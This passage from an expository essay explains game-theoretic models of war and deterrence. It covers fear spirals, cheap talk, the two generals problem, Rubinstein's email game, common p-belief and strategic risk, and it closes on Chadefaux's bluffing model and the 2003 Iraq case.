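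The usual historical example is 1914, when Russian officers thought a European war was inevitable and feared losing it before they could start fighting. But governments that attack for gain also say they acted out of fear. In their later survey *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) acknowledge the historian Fritz Fischer's argument that Germany wanted territory and markets, and say the debate shows how hard it is to tell what the true motives were.

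### Can talking help?

If private hostility causes the trouble, it is hard to solve by having the two leaders tell each other that they are peaceful. Every leader, hostile or not, wants the other side to hold its fire and so has a reason to claim to be a dove. Baliga and Sjöström also show that an honest-looking arrangement, in which leaders whose cost is below some cutoff say "hawk" and the rest say "dove", makes conflict certain.

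They found a less obvious arrangement that does work. The most aggressive leaders and the most peaceful ones both say "dove", and those in between say "hawk". In the example with $d=30$, their equations put the dividing lines at costs of 2.5 and 7.5, so that one leader in eight is very tough, two in eight are fairly tough and five in eight are peaceable. What happens next depends on who has met whom:

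| | Other side very tough ("dove") | Other side fairly tough ("hawk") | Other side peaceable ("dove") |
|---|---|---|---|
| This side very tough ("dove") | Both attack | Both attack | Only this side attacks |
| This side fairly tough ("hawk") | Both attack | Both hold | Both attack |
| This side peaceable ("dove") | Only the other attacks | Both attack | Both hold |

No leader gains by sending a different message. Very tough leaders say "dove" to catch a peaceable opponent off guard. Fairly tough leaders mostly want to do whatever the other side does, and saying "hawk" removes all doubt about what that will be. A leader with a cost of 5 expects a payoff of −3.75 from saying "hawk", about −4.4 from saying "dove" and then attacking, and −5 from saying "dove" and trusting an opponent who also says "dove".

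Two "dove" messages stop fear from spreading because they rule out the fairly tough leaders, who would have passed it from hostile leaders to peaceable ones. A peaceable leader who hears "dove" still faces a one-in-six chance that the opponent is very tough, but the average loss from that risk is 5, which is less than the loss from striking.

In this example, both sides always attack if they cannot talk. If they can, they keep the peace 45 per cent of the time, one side attacks a trusting opponent 16 per cent of the time, and both attack 39 per cent of the time. If the gain from striking first shrinks until only one leader in 200 is truly hostile, the chance of peace rises to about 75 per cent, and it approaches certainty as such leaders become rarer. Talk alone, however it is arranged, cannot prevent every attack on a trusting leader, because a truly hostile leader will never reveal his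 hostility.

Baliga and Sjöström match these types to historical leaders. Hitler was an insincere dove because he signed a naval agreement in 1935 that limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one, and he did not intend to keep it. Ronald Reagan was a hawk who could cooperate because he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded arms control agreements with it. These labels are easy to apply in hindsight, but Britain's leaders in 1935 had to decide without knowing the outcome.

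Talk fails if truly hostile leaders are common, because no message could persuade a peaceable leader to risk holding back. It also fails if the advantage of striking first is so great that both sides are known to prefer it, or if the danger comes from faulty warning systems rather than doubts about motives. In their 2024 survey, Baliga and Sjöström conclude that talk or costly signals may help, but that in general only a binding peace treaty prevents mutual fear from causing an attack. Nobody can enforce such a treaty between nuclear powers.

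An outsider's public message can make the spiral worse. Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* adds an extremist who knows how hostile one leader is and wants that leader to act aggressively. The extremist stages a provocation only when the leader is wavering and would otherwise have stayed peaceful. The other side then prepares to fight, so the wavering leader does too. One of the paper's examples is the attack on the Indian Parliament in December 2001 by militants with Pakistani intelligence backing, after which India mobilised for war. The leaders cannot agree to ignore the provocation, because the other side has learned from it that the leader was wavering. The absence of a provocation also does harm, because it suggests that the leader was not wavering, and wavering leaders would mostly have kept the peace.

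### If the game resembles chicken

All of this assumes that a leader who expects an attack wants to attack too. In the game of chicken, named after a contest between drivers who race towards each other until one swerves, a leader who expects the other side to stand firm wants to back down. An example is a dispute over territory that either side could easily seize but neither thinks is worth a war.

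Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, show that fear then has the opposite effect. Leaders who are only mildly tempted to attack will back down because the other side might be truly hostile. Their caution encourages bolder leaders to press on, which makes more of the mildly tempted leaders back down.

Suppose instead that the gain from moving alone is 10 and the loss from yielding is 1, with costs again spread evenly between 0 and 20. Half of the leaders would move if they were sure of meeting no resistance. Because the other side may also move, only about 34 per cent do, so in this case the two sides' doubts about each other make both more cautious.

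The effect of a reputation for hostility also reverses. Suppose both governments know that one is, on average, more hostile. In chicken, the milder government gives way and the more hostile one grows bolder. When striking first is an advantage, the milder government feels more threatened, so a lower level of private hostility is enough to make it attack. Threatening language that wins a contest over territory could therefore provoke an attack from a government that fears losing its missiles.

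A single crisis can contain both games. In the 2024 survey, Baliga and Sjöström model a move into disputed territory as chicken and a decision to attack first as the game in which fear spreads. Fear makes a government back away while the dispute is over territory, but makes it attack if the crisis then convinces both sides that whoever strikes first will have the advantage.

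## What if the shared knowledge is almost, but not fully, common?

Schelling's two sides kept the peace because each knew how likely the other was to attack by mistake, and each knew that the other knew. Real governments learn about each other from reports that may be wrong and messages that may not arrive. Computer scientists and game theorists have found situations in which even a little doubt of this kind does a lot of harm, because twenty layers of shared knowledge work no better than one, and much worse than the unlimited layers of common knowledge.

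### Two generals and a messenger

Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills with the enemy in the valley between them. The general of the first division learns whether the enemy is ready for battle. If the enemy is unprepared and both divisions attack at dawn, they win. A division that attacks alone or attacks a prepared enemy suffers a disaster. The generals can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture.

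Suppose the first general learns that the enemy is unprepared and sends word to the second, who will not attack without the news. The first general will not attack yet either, because the messenger may not have arrived. The second general receives the message and sends a confirmation, but he knows that the first general is waiting for it and cannot tell whether it arrives. So he needs a confirmation of the confirmation, and the first general then needs to know that this one arrived, and so on. Morris and Shin (1996) use this story in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* to introduce the general result that if every message can fail and the generals insist on never attacking alone, no system of messages ever lets them attack.

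Joseph Halpern explains why in *A computer scientist looks at game theory*. Whenever the generals attack under such a system, the attack must be common knowledge between them, and messages that might fail cannot create common knowledge.

The result depends on the demand for certainty. Suppose the army's commander writes the orders in advance. The first general must attack whenever he learns that the enemy is unprepared, and the second must attack if a message reaches him. If one messenger in ten disappears, the divisions attack together nine out of ten times that the enemy is unprepared. Morris and Shin show that these are the best orders when messengers are reliable enough. As long as both generals obey, neither needs to know what the other knows beyond the first message, but rival governments have no common commander to give such orders.

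### The electronic mail game

The economist Ariel Rubinstein published a version in 1989 in which each player decides for himself. Lederman works through it with small numbers in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (2017). A fair coin decides whether conditions are good or bad, and then the two players, Row and Column, each make a safe or a bold choice. The safe choice always has a payoff of 0. The bold choice has a payoff of 1 if conditions are good and the other player is also bold, and −2 otherwise.

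Only Row sees the coin. If conditions are good, his computer sends a message to Column's. Each computer automatically answers every message it receives, but each message has a one in ten chance of being lost. Eventually one is lost, and the exchange stops. Each player's screen then shows how many messages their own computer sent.

If Row's screen shows 0, conditions are bad and he plays safe. If Column's screen shows 0, either the coin came up bad, which had a chance of 1/2, or it came up good and Row's message vanished, which had a chance of 1/20. She therefore thinks it ten times as likely that conditions are bad. Even if Row is certain to be bold when conditions are good, her bold choice is worth at most

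$$\tfrac{1}{11}(1)+\tfrac{10}{11}(-2)=-\tfrac{19}{11},$$

or about −1.7. She plays safe.

If Row's screen shows 1, he knows that conditions are good but has received no answer. Either his message was lost, which had a 10 per cent chance, or it arrived and Column's answer was lost, which had a 9 per cent chance. So he puts a probability of 10/19 on Column's screen showing 0, in which case she plays safe. Playing bold is then worth at most −11/19 to him, so he plays safe too. If Column's screen shows 1, she faces the same odds about whether Row's screen shows 1 or 2. Since he plays safe at 1, she also plays safe.

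The same step works at every number. A player who has sent $t$ messages always thinks it more likely than not that the last one vanished before the other player saw it. If $\varepsilon$ is the chance that a message vanishes, the probability is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon}=\frac{1}{2-\varepsilon}>\frac12.$$

A reply can be lost only if the message it answers arrived, so the earlier message is always slightly more likely to have been lost. Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2022), in *Rubinstein's Proof*, carry out the induction with payoffs of 2, 0 and −4 and get the same result: both players play safe, however many messages they have exchanged.

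Better equipment does not help. If only one message in a thousand vanished, the computers would exchange about a thousand on average, and each player would know that the other knew, to hundreds of levels, that conditions were good. Yet each would still face a chance of just over 50 per cent that their own last message had vanished. Both players could be bold if the equipment were perfect, but neither ever is if there is even a small failure rate. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describe this as a sharp discontinuity in what theorists should predict.

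The size of the penalty matters, though. A player who loses 2 by being bold alone needs a two-thirds chance that the other will be bold, and after an unanswered message he never puts that chance above a half. If the penalty were 0.5, a one-third chance would be enough, so Row could be bold after sending a single message, because he would put the chance that it had arrived at 47 per cent.

### One message instead of a thousand

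The simplest repair is to stop the computers from confirming messages. If Row's computer sends one message and Column's never replies, Row can be bold whenever conditions are good, because his expected payoff is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. Column can be bold whenever the message arrives. Morris and Shin describe the generals who confirm everything as exceptionally foolish. When Row expects a confirmation, not receiving one makes him less confident that his message arrived, whereas without confirmations he remains 90 per cent confident.

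The idea that explains the difference comes from Monderer and Samet (1989), *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*. For a given probability $p$, a fact is *common $p$-belief* if both players think it at least $p$ likely, both think it at least $p$ likely that both do, and so on without end. Common $p$-belief also has a finite test, like Aumann's for common knowledge. A fact $E$ is common $p$-belief if some event $H$ has happened and, whenever $H$ happens, both players think $H$ at least $p$ likely and $E$ at least $p$ likely.

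With a single message, $H$ is the event that it arrives. Row thinks this 90 per cent likely and Column is certain of it, so there is common 90 per cent belief in the good conditions. When messages are answered automatically, no event passes the test for any $p$ of one half or more, because one player always thinks the other probably didn't receive the latest message.

Monderer and Samet proved that common $p$-belief is a good substitute for common knowledge in games with finitely many choices. If each player does strictly better by keeping to an arrangement when the payoffs are common knowledge, the same holds when the payoffs are common $p$-belief for some $p$ below 1. How high $p$ must be depends on the stakes.

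For two nuclear powers, the arrangement is that both wait. Each will wait only if it puts the chance of attack no higher than its break-even belief, $q^*$, so $p$ has to be at least $1-q^*$. In the two illustrative cases from the section on layers of knowledge, that minimum is 83 per cent for vulnerable forces and 1 per cent for secure ones.

The gap matters because a requirement below one half is almost impossible to miss. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris proved that if both sides start from the same probabilities, and an event has a chance of $1-\delta$, then for any $p$ below one half the event is common $p$-belief with probability at least

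$$1-\delta\,\frac{1-p}{1-2p}.$$

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that at least one government is set on attacking. If forces are secure, the formula guarantees that both sides can wait almost 95 per cent of the time, however badly they communicate. It gives no such guarantee when forces are vulnerable, because $p$ is then above one half. In that case, a bad enough communication system could keep two governments from ever trusting each other, even if both are almost certainly peaceful.

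Counting layers of high confidence is a poor way to check for common $p$-belief. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) shows this with an example using a fair die. The first player learns the exact number if it is 3 or 4, and otherwise learns only whether it is in the pair 1–2 or the pair 5–6. The second player learns only whether the number is in the group 1, 3 and 4 or the group 2, 5 and 6. The fact in question is that the number is 3 or less, and "likely" means a probability of at least 60 per cent.

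The die shows 3. The first player is certain of the fact, and the second thinks it likely. The second also thinks it two-thirds likely that the first thinks the fact likely, which is true if the number is 1 or 3. She thinks it two-thirds likely that the first thinks that she thinks the fact likely, which is true if it is 3 or 4. Every longer chain of this kind also holds. But she thinks it only one-third likely that both are true, since that requires a 3, and so the fact is not common 60 per cent belief. Morris proves that every such chain can hold at 99 per cent, almost all the time, for a fact that is never common belief even at 51 per cent. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proposes a different measure, for which believing the statements one at a time and believing them jointly give the same result.

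Common $p$-belief also works less well when the players have a continuous range of choices. Morris and Shin imagine two generals in peacetime who want to meet on a long street, at a bar at one end in dry weather and a restaurant at the other end in wet weather. One sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is wrong 5 per cent of the time. Each hedges against a wrong forecast by moving a little towards the other end, and each knows that the other hedges. The gap between the dry-weather and wet-weather spots shrinks by 10 per cent every time either general adjusts to the other, so the only stable plan is to meet at the same spot in all weathers. Governments would have a similar difficulty if they tried to match each other's alert levels while adjusting them finely to the danger, though alert systems usually have only a handful of levels, which are easier to match.

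### Do the players have to be so clever?

Lederman thinks the mail game and the generals' problem show that something is wrong with the theory. He imagines generals who exchange seventeen messages, still don't attack, and tell their queen, "Your highness, with only seventeen messages, we just weren't ready to attack". People in laboratory versions of these games often choose the bold action after a few messages, and Lederman argues that this makes sense.

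Lederman blames an assumption that theorists usually leave in the background. The induction needs Column to know that Row is rational, Row to know that Column knows it, and so on for as many levels as there are messages. People can be perfectly rational without knowing this about each other. He imagines generals who have never met, each of whom suspects that the other may be a fanatic who would attack no matter what. They may then rationally attack together, even if both are sensible.

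In his version of the mail game, suppose Column thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Row is a type who is bold after sending one message, even though the odds are against him. The other type of Row waits until he has sent two. If Column has sent one message, she puts the chance that Row will be bold at 60 per cent plus 9/19 of the remaining 40 per cent, or about 79 per cent. Being bold then has an expected payoff of about 0.37 for her, so it is rational. Other rational types of both players, who do not expect to meet anyone irrational, can be bold after two messages because they expect to meet players like her.

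The repair works because the suspected fanatic is irrational in a way that helps. The equivalent in a nuclear crisis would be a government that might hold its fire out of unreasonable trust. Leaders usually worry instead that an opponent might attack for no good reason, and that fear makes waiting less attractive. So Lederman's argument weakens the claim that deterrence needs common knowledge, but it does little to reassure a government that has vulnerable forces and fears a reckless enemy.

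### Messages that arrive late

Common knowledge can fail even if every message arrives. Suppose a message takes either one or two seconds, and neither side knows which. Two seconds after sending it, the sender knows that the receiver has it. But the receiver may have only just got it and may think it took one second, so the sender has to wait another second to be sure the receiver knows that the sender knows. Each further layer takes another second, and common knowledge requires infinitely many layers, so the two sides never reach it. Gonczarowski and Moses (2024), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, point out that, by this logic, two people who shake hands on a deal do not have common knowledge of it, since their brains register the handshake at slightly different moments.

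One proposed definition ties each side's knowledge to an event on that side instead of to a shared instant. When the sender sends a message, she knows that the receiver will know, when he receives it, that she knew when she sent it, and so on. By this definition, a letter that a reliable pigeon takes seven or eight hours to deliver creates common knowledge between the writer when she sends it and the reader when he receives it.

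Their generals want to attack at sundown and need an hour to prepare. At about noon, the first sends a messenger who is certain to arrive in one to two hours. The first general can start preparing when he sends the messenger, and the second when the messenger arrives. Both can see the sun go down, so they can attack at the same time.

Without such a signal, coordination can fail again. Morris and Shin consider generals who have no synchronised clocks and who lose heavily for every second that one of them fights alone. Each wants to start only when sure that the other already has, so neither ever starts. Gonczarowski and Moses say that their new definition does not help in the mail game either, because messages there can be lost. For nuclear rivals, the definition suits a slow but dependable channel and a pledge that takes effect at a time both can read off a clock. It does not help with a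 warning that may never arrive.

### Slightly different readings

Common knowledge may fail even when no message is lost, because people who look at the same thing differ slightly in what they see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Lederman in which Alice and Bob look at a toy sailboat with a 300-centimetre mast. They seem to have common knowledge that the mast is taller than one metre. But if it looks 300 centimetres tall to Alice, it may look 299 to Bob, who would then have to allow that it looks 298 to Alice. 200 such steps lead down to one metre so, on this argument, they lack that common knowledge. Not everyone accepts the argument, but in some games small private errors of this kind are enough to destroy cooperation.

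Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, brought this idea to deterrence. (The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the final version in 2010.) Two sides decide at the same time, period after period, whether to keep the peace or attack. Each gains $\pi$ from every peaceful period and values a gain in the next period at a fraction $\delta$ of the same gain now, so lasting peace is worth

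$$V=\frac{\pi}{1-\delta}.$$

The first attack ends the game, and each side receives $F$, $W$ or $S$, as in the earlier payoff table. Chassang and Padró i Miquel assume that $F > W > S$, so it is always better to go first and never good to be caught waiting.

Both sides attacking at once is therefore always a possible outcome, and they ask when peace is possible as well. If all the payoffs are common knowledge, the condition is simply

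$$V\ge F.$$

Peace requires that neither side be tempted to attack a peaceful opponent. $S$ and $W$ do not matter, because neither side fears attack when both expect peace to last.

Now suppose that the value of peace varies from period to period, and that before choosing, each side gets its own reading of it with a small error. In the most peaceful outcome possible, each side keeps the peace if its reading is above some cutoff. Consider a side whose reading falls exactly on the cutoff. It thinks the other's reading is as likely to be below the cutoff as above it, so it gives a 50 per cent chance to an attack. To be on the cutoff it must also be indifferent between its two choices:

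$$\tfrac12 V+\tfrac12 S=\tfrac12 F+\tfrac12 W.$$

Peace therefore survives only if its value lies above this point, which requires

$$V-F>W-S.$$

By the earlier formula, this is the same as requiring a break-even belief above 50 per cent. Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove that the condition still holds as errors in the readings shrink towards zero and the chance that one side attacks while the other waits becomes negligible. *Strategic risk*, the risk that the other side acts unexpectedly because its information differs, therefore determines whether there is peace even when such surprises almost never happen.

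| | Vulnerable forces | Secure forces |
|---|---|---|
| $V-F$ | 10 | 98 |
| $W-S$ | 50 | 1 |
| Is peace possible with common knowledge? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it possible with slightly different readings? | No | Yes |
| Value that peace must exceed with different readings (it is worth 0) | 40 | −97 |

Both cases are peaceful under common knowledge, since 0 is more than −10 and −98. When each side has its own reading, only the case with secure forces stays peaceful.

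A chain of worries explains why the vulnerable side attacks. Suppose readings can be off by one point either way, and an American government reads the value of peace as 0. The Russians may read −2, and would then think the Americans might read −4. Five such steps lead to −10, where peace is worth no more than a successful first strike. A government with any lower reading attacks whatever it expects the other side to do. Governments with slightly higher readings attack because they fear such a government, as Baliga and Sjöström's leaders did, and so on until peace is worth 40. If readings were a hundred times more accurate, the chain to −10 would have five hundred steps instead of five, but the outcome would be the same.

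The condition can also be written as $V-W>F-S$, which means that what both sides lose by fighting must be greater than the first-strike advantage. With vulnerable forces the loss is 50 and the advantage 90, and with secure forces they are 99 and 2. If striking first brought no advantage, peace would always meet the condition. Morris and Shin find something similar for their generals. If a failed attack hurt both generals equally, instead of only the one who attacked alone, they could nearly always attack together when the enemy was very likely to be unprepared, under any system of messages.

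The history of the Cold War does not bear out the prediction for vulnerable forces. When Schelling and Ellsberg wrote, both superpowers depended heavily on bombers that a surprise attack might destroy on the ground, yet no war followed. Perhaps the payoff from a first strike never looked as high as −10. Or perhaps leaders do not follow chains of worry through five steps, let alone five hundred, which would fit Lederman's view.

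### Guns and bombs

Under common knowledge, adding weapons to both sides always helps because it lowers $F$. Under strategic risk, it also lowers $S$, and if $S falls$ faster than $F$ and $W$ together, the fear of being struck first grows more than the temptation to strike shrinks.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel illustrate this with a contest for a prize in which each side's expected share equals its share of the weapons. Each side also suffers damage that depends on the other's weapons. A surprise attack effectively multiplies the attacker's weapons and reduces the victim's. In the made-up example below, the prize is worth 10, both sides start with equal arsenals, and surprise doubles the attacker's weapons and halves the victim's.

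| | Light weapons | Middling weapons | Very destructive weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage done by a halved, full and doubled arsenal | 1, 2, 4 | 5, 20, 80 | 100, 100, 100 |
| Payoff from striking first, $F$ | 7 | 3 | −92 |
| Payoff if both strike, $W$ | 3 | −15 | −95 |
| Payoff from being struck first, $S$ | −2 | −78 | −98 |
| Value peace must reach with common knowledge | 7 | 3 | −92 |
| Value peace must exceed with different readings | 12 | 66 | −89 |

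If peace is worth 20, all three cases stay peaceful under common knowledge. When the two sides have different readings, peace holds with the light weapons and the very destructive ones, but the middling ones lead to war. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that this could explain why many scholars credit nuclear weapons with keeping the Cold War from becoming open war, while semi-automatic rifles seem to fuel civil wars in Africa. Baliga and Sjöström reach a related conclusion in *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020), finding that the chance of war does not always fall as war becomes more damaging.

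The comparison between guns and bombs is a little misleading for nuclear strategy. Nuclear weapons count as very destructive here only if half an arsenal can do nearly as much damage as all of it. The vulnerable nuclear forces in the earlier table do not meet this condition. If a surprise attack could destroy almost every missile, the attacker would suffer little and the victim a great deal, and the nuclear powers would be in the middle column or somewhere worse.

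Inequality can help too, which is impossible under common knowledge. If the two sides differ, the condition becomes

$$(V-F_1)(V-F_2)>(W_1-S_1)(W_2-S_2),$$

with both terms on the left positive. Take the middling weapons and let one side's arsenal become overwhelmingly larger. The weaker side now does equally badly whether it fights back at once or is caught waiting, so it has nothing to gain by pre-empting, and the right-hand side falls to zero. The stronger side would win the whole prize by attacking, but the weaker side's surviving weapons would do damage worth 5. Its gain of 5 is less than the 20 it gets from peace, and it leaves its neighbour alone. The weaker side has to keep enough weapons to do that damage.

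Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008), in *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances*, apply the model to the missile defences that President George W. Bush ordered in 2002. A defence reduces the harm its owner would suffer in a surprise attack, so the owner fears one less. It also protects the owner from retaliation, which makes attacking more tempting. The first effect matters only in the opening round of a war, while the second lasts throughout. For governments that care about the future, the defence therefore makes peace harder unless it helps far more against a surprise attack than in an exchange that both sides start together. An ally that promises to help only the victim of an unprovoked attack reduces the fear without adding to the temptation, provided that the ally can tell who attacked first.

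### What the model leaves out

Chassang and Padró i Miquel deliberately omit bargaining, leaders whose interests differ from their country's, and promises that a state may later break. They also treat the arsenals as fixed, so neither side can respond to danger by building safer forces, as Ellsberg wanted the United States to do.

Some other omissions matter more for nuclear weapons. $F$, $W$ and $S$ are fixed in advance, so retaliation is automatic, and the model leaves out doubts about whether a ruined country would retaliate. The private readings concern the value of peace, while the private information that worries nuclear planners is mostly about forces, such as where the submarines are and how many missiles would survive. Both sides learn after each period what peace was worth, so suspicion never builds up. They cannot communicate, and they have no satellites or radar. A government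 learns that the other has attacked only once the attack has succeeded, or if both attacked at the same moment.

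## Can two states fight when both know the truth but one is unsure the other does?

In the Confirmed case described earlier, both governments know that Russia could retaliate, but Russian leaders do not know that the Americans know it. This gap does little harm if the forces are secure. The political scientist Thomas Chadefaux, in *What the Enemy Knows* (*British Journal of Political Science*, 2020), shows that the same kind of gap can cause war between two bargaining states, even if neither fears a surprise attack.

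Scholars often explain such wars by mutual optimism, in which both sides expect to do well in a fight, so no settlement satisfies both. Fey and Ramsay argued in 2007 that this explanation is incoherent, because each side should infer from the other's willingness to fight that it has been too optimistic. Slantchev and Tarar reply in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Cause of War* (2011) that this conclusion depends on two implausible assumptions, and that war becomes possible if either is relaxed. The war Chadefaux describes does not require mutual optimism, since it breaks out when both sides know who is weaker.

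### Why a weak state bluffs

Two states, A and B, dispute a territory worth 1. A demands a share, and B either accepts or fights. The winner of a war takes the whole territory, but both sides suffer losses from fighting. A is either weak or strong and knows which. B may have found out, perhaps through a spy, but A doesn't know whether B has.

Suppose that A wins a war with probability 0.2 if it is weak and 0.7 if it is strong, and that war costs each side 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.7 to B against a weak A and 0.2 against a strong one. For simplicity, suppose also that A can demand only 0.3, the most that B will concede if it knows A is weak, or 0.6, which is what a strong A could expect from fighting.

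| State | Probability | What B expects from fighting | B's answer to a demand of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is weak and B knows | 0.1 | 0.7 | Fights |
| A is weak and B does not know | 0.2 | about 0.34 | Accepts |
| A is strong and B does not know | 0.5 | about 0.34 | Accepts |
| A is strong and B knows | 0.2 | 0.2 | Accepts |

If B has learned nothing, it puts the chance that A is weak at 2 in 7 and expects 0.34 from fighting. It therefore accepts the demand, which leaves it 0.4.

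A strong A demands 0.6 and always gets it. A weak A thinks there is a one-in-three chance that B knows. If it demands 0.6 anyway, it expects

$$\tfrac23(0.6)+\tfrac13(0.2-0.1)\approx 0.43,$$

compared with a certain 0.3 from an honest demand. So it bluffs, A demands 0.6 in every state, and war comes with probability 0.1.

That war happens only in the first row, where both sides know that A is weak. If A also knew that B knew, it would demand 0.3 and B would accept. Instead A gets 0.1 on average. A's weakness is mutual knowledge in that row but not common knowledge by Aumann's definition, because A cannot rule out that B has learned nothing, and if B had learned nothing, it could not rule out that A is strong.

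Letting A make any demand it likes would not bring peace. A strong A can get 0.6 by fighting, so any peaceful arrangement must give it at least that much. A weak A would have to ask for 0.3 or less, because a B that knew the truth would fight over a larger demand. But a weak A could expect at least 0.43 by copying the strong A's demand.

In general, let $p_w$ and $p_s$ be A's chances of winning when weak and when strong, $c$ the cost of war to each side, and $k$ the chance a weak A gives to B's knowing. Copying the strong demand beats honesty, and peace can't be guaranteed, whenever

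$$k<1-\frac{2c}{p_s-p_w}.$$

In the example, if B never learns anything, every bluff works and nobody fights. As B's chance of discovering A's weakness rises towards the limit of 60 per cent, the overall chance of war rises towards 18 per cent, because A keeps bluffing and B catches it more often. Above 60 per cent, a weak A stops bluffing and there is no war, but only if A knows how good B's intelligence is.

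### More offers and more talk

It seems A could avoid the war by making a high demand first and lowering it if B refuses. Chadefaux's supplementary material adds a second round of bargaining, in which B can accept, wait for another offer or fight at once. It also allows B many degrees of certainty about whether A is strong, which Chadefaux explains using three types. A "gullible" B is fairly sure that A is strong, a "medium" B thinks the odds are even, and a "skeptical" B is nearly certain that A is weak.

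If a weak A might bluff in both rounds, a skeptical B could face two inflated demands and fight. Peace therefore requires that a weak A be certain to be honest in at least one round. It won't be honest in the first, because B might be gullible and fall for a bluff. It will be honest in the second only if the gullible and medium types have already accepted, so that any B still bargaining must be skeptical.

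A weak A can arrange that by bluffing rarely in the first round, which makes a high demand believable even to the medium type. But if skeptics are rare, it does better by bluffing more often. The gullible type then accepts at once, the medium type holds out and gets another high demand in the second round, and the skeptic fights. Adding a round lets A exploit the less suspicious types one after another, but it does not eliminate the war.

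Even unlimited rounds may not help, because a skeptical B won't wait for ever. It can fight now and expect $1-p_w-c$. The best share it can hope for later is $1-p_w+c$, and if a gain one round later is worth only a fraction $\delta$ of the same gain now, it will wait $t$ rounds only if

$$\delta^{t}(1-p_w+c)>1-p_w-c.$$

With $p_w=0.4$, $c=0.1$ and $\delta=0.9$, B waits for about three rounds, and Chadefaux notes that four types of B may then be enough to make peace impossible. Faster bargaining helps, because B would wait for 33 rounds if each round of delay reduced its payoff by only 1 per cent.

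B cannot convince A that it knows A's weakness simply by saying so. A B that has discovered nothing would say the same, because it would get 0.7 instead of 0.4 if A believed it. A therefore learns nothing from the message and goes on bluffing, and Chadefaux shows that the probability of war is exactly the same as if B had said nothing. Talk could help the leaders in Baliga and Sjöström's model because some of them gained by admitting that they were fairly tough, but no B gains by admitting that it has discovered nothing.

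Evidence would be more convincing than words, but B might lose its spy by showing it to A. In the example, B would also gain nothing, because A would lower its demand to 0.3, leaving B with 0.7, the same as it expects from fighting. This is partly because A makes all the offers. If B could make counter-offers, it would get some of the savings from avoiding war and might be willing to risk the spy.

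### Saddam Hussein's missing weapons

Chadefaux illustrates the argument with Iraq in 2003 and quotes from Saddam Hussein's conversation with the FBI on 11 June 2004, after his capture. Saddam would be the weak A, who no longer had chemical, biological or nuclear weapons but did not want to look defenceless. The case matches the row in which war breaks out only if Washington knew that the weapons were gone and Saddam doubted that it knew. Most of the evidence suggests that Washington did not know and that Saddam thought it did.

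The journalist Steve Coll told Young (2024), in *Humanizing, Not Sanitizing, Saddam*, that the confusion began in the summer of 1991, after Iraq's defeat in Kuwait. Saddam ordered his son-in-law, Hussain Kamel, to destroy the weapons stocks, largely in secret. Kamel kept no records, and officials lied to the United Nations inspectors about the programmes' history. The inspectors found no weapons but could see that the Iraqis were hiding something. Coll thinks Saddam wanted sanctions lifted quickly but could not bear to disarm publicly, which would have humiliated him and might have invited an attack.

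Washington did not know that Iraq's weapons were gone. The presidential WMD Commission concluded that American analysts had reported what they believed about Saddam's programmes and were "simply wrong". But Saddam thought Washington did know. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), Baghdad assumed this when it made critical decisions about inspectors in 1998, because it took for granted that a superpower must be well informed. Coll, who worked from recordings of Saddam's private meetings, says the same in Schifrin, Sagalyn and Merchant's *The Achilles Trap offers a new look at Saddam Hussein's relationship with the U.S.* (2024), a PBS interview. Saddam thought the CIA was omniscient and treated the accusation that he still had weapons as a game that Iraq could not win by cooperating.

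Iraq was therefore close to the reverse of Chadefaux's case. A weak A that is sure B knows the truth makes an honest demand, and the model predicts peace. But in the model A's beliefs about B are correct on average, and Saddam's were badly wrong. He thought the Americans already knew the truth, so he saw little point in proving it to them. A few months before the invasion, even some of his closest associates still did not know, or did not believe, that the programmes were gone, according to Geary (2024), a CIA historian's review of Coll's *The Achilles Trap*.

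Iran is a better candidate for the role of B. In the FBI's summary of the June conversation, as quoted in The Spokesman-Review, the threat from Iran was "the major factor" in Saddam's refusal to let inspectors return. He worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about what the United States might do. RFE/RL reported in 2004 that American inspectors reached a similar conclusion after the invasion, finding that Iraq had used a strategy of deliberate ambiguity mainly to deter Iran. If so, the bluff may have deterred Iran while helping to bring on a war with the United States, a possibility that a two-player model leaves out.

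Saddam had reasons to present it as a bluff, though. A prisoner explaining the loss of his country might well prefer a clever bluff to a muddle. In the interviews collected in *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI* (Battle 2009), he also admits that destroying weapons without UN supervision was a mistake. Geary stresses that Saddam and his circle saw the inspectors as part of an American effort to remove him, at a time when Washington was in fact trying to provoke a coup. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) describes a regime for which neither confession nor denial seemed likely to end sanctions, and whose leaders had trouble controlling their subordinates. The regime could have acted as it did for these reasons without trying to appear strong.

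It is also doubtful that any deal would have satisfied both sides. Coll told Young that Saddam believed the Americans were too afraid of casualties to invade, which is a mistake about their willingness to fight, not about what they knew. Historians still dispute what Washington wanted. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides them into a security school, which stresses fears about Iraq's weapons and links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which thinks the aim was to preserve and extend American dominance. If the hegemony school is right, proof that Iraq had disarmed might not have prevented the invasion. The case shows how badly two governments can misjudge each other's knowledge, but it is poor evidence for Chadefaux's mechanism.

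### How far this reaches nuclear war

In the model, bluffing makes war unavoidable only if $2c$ is less than $p_s-p_w$. Since two probabilities can differ by at most 1, each side's cost of war must be below half the value of the prize. In the example, it must be below 0.25. If it were 0.3, A could demand 0.5 whether weak or strong. Every B would accept, and a strong A would prefer this to the 0.4 it could expect from fighting.

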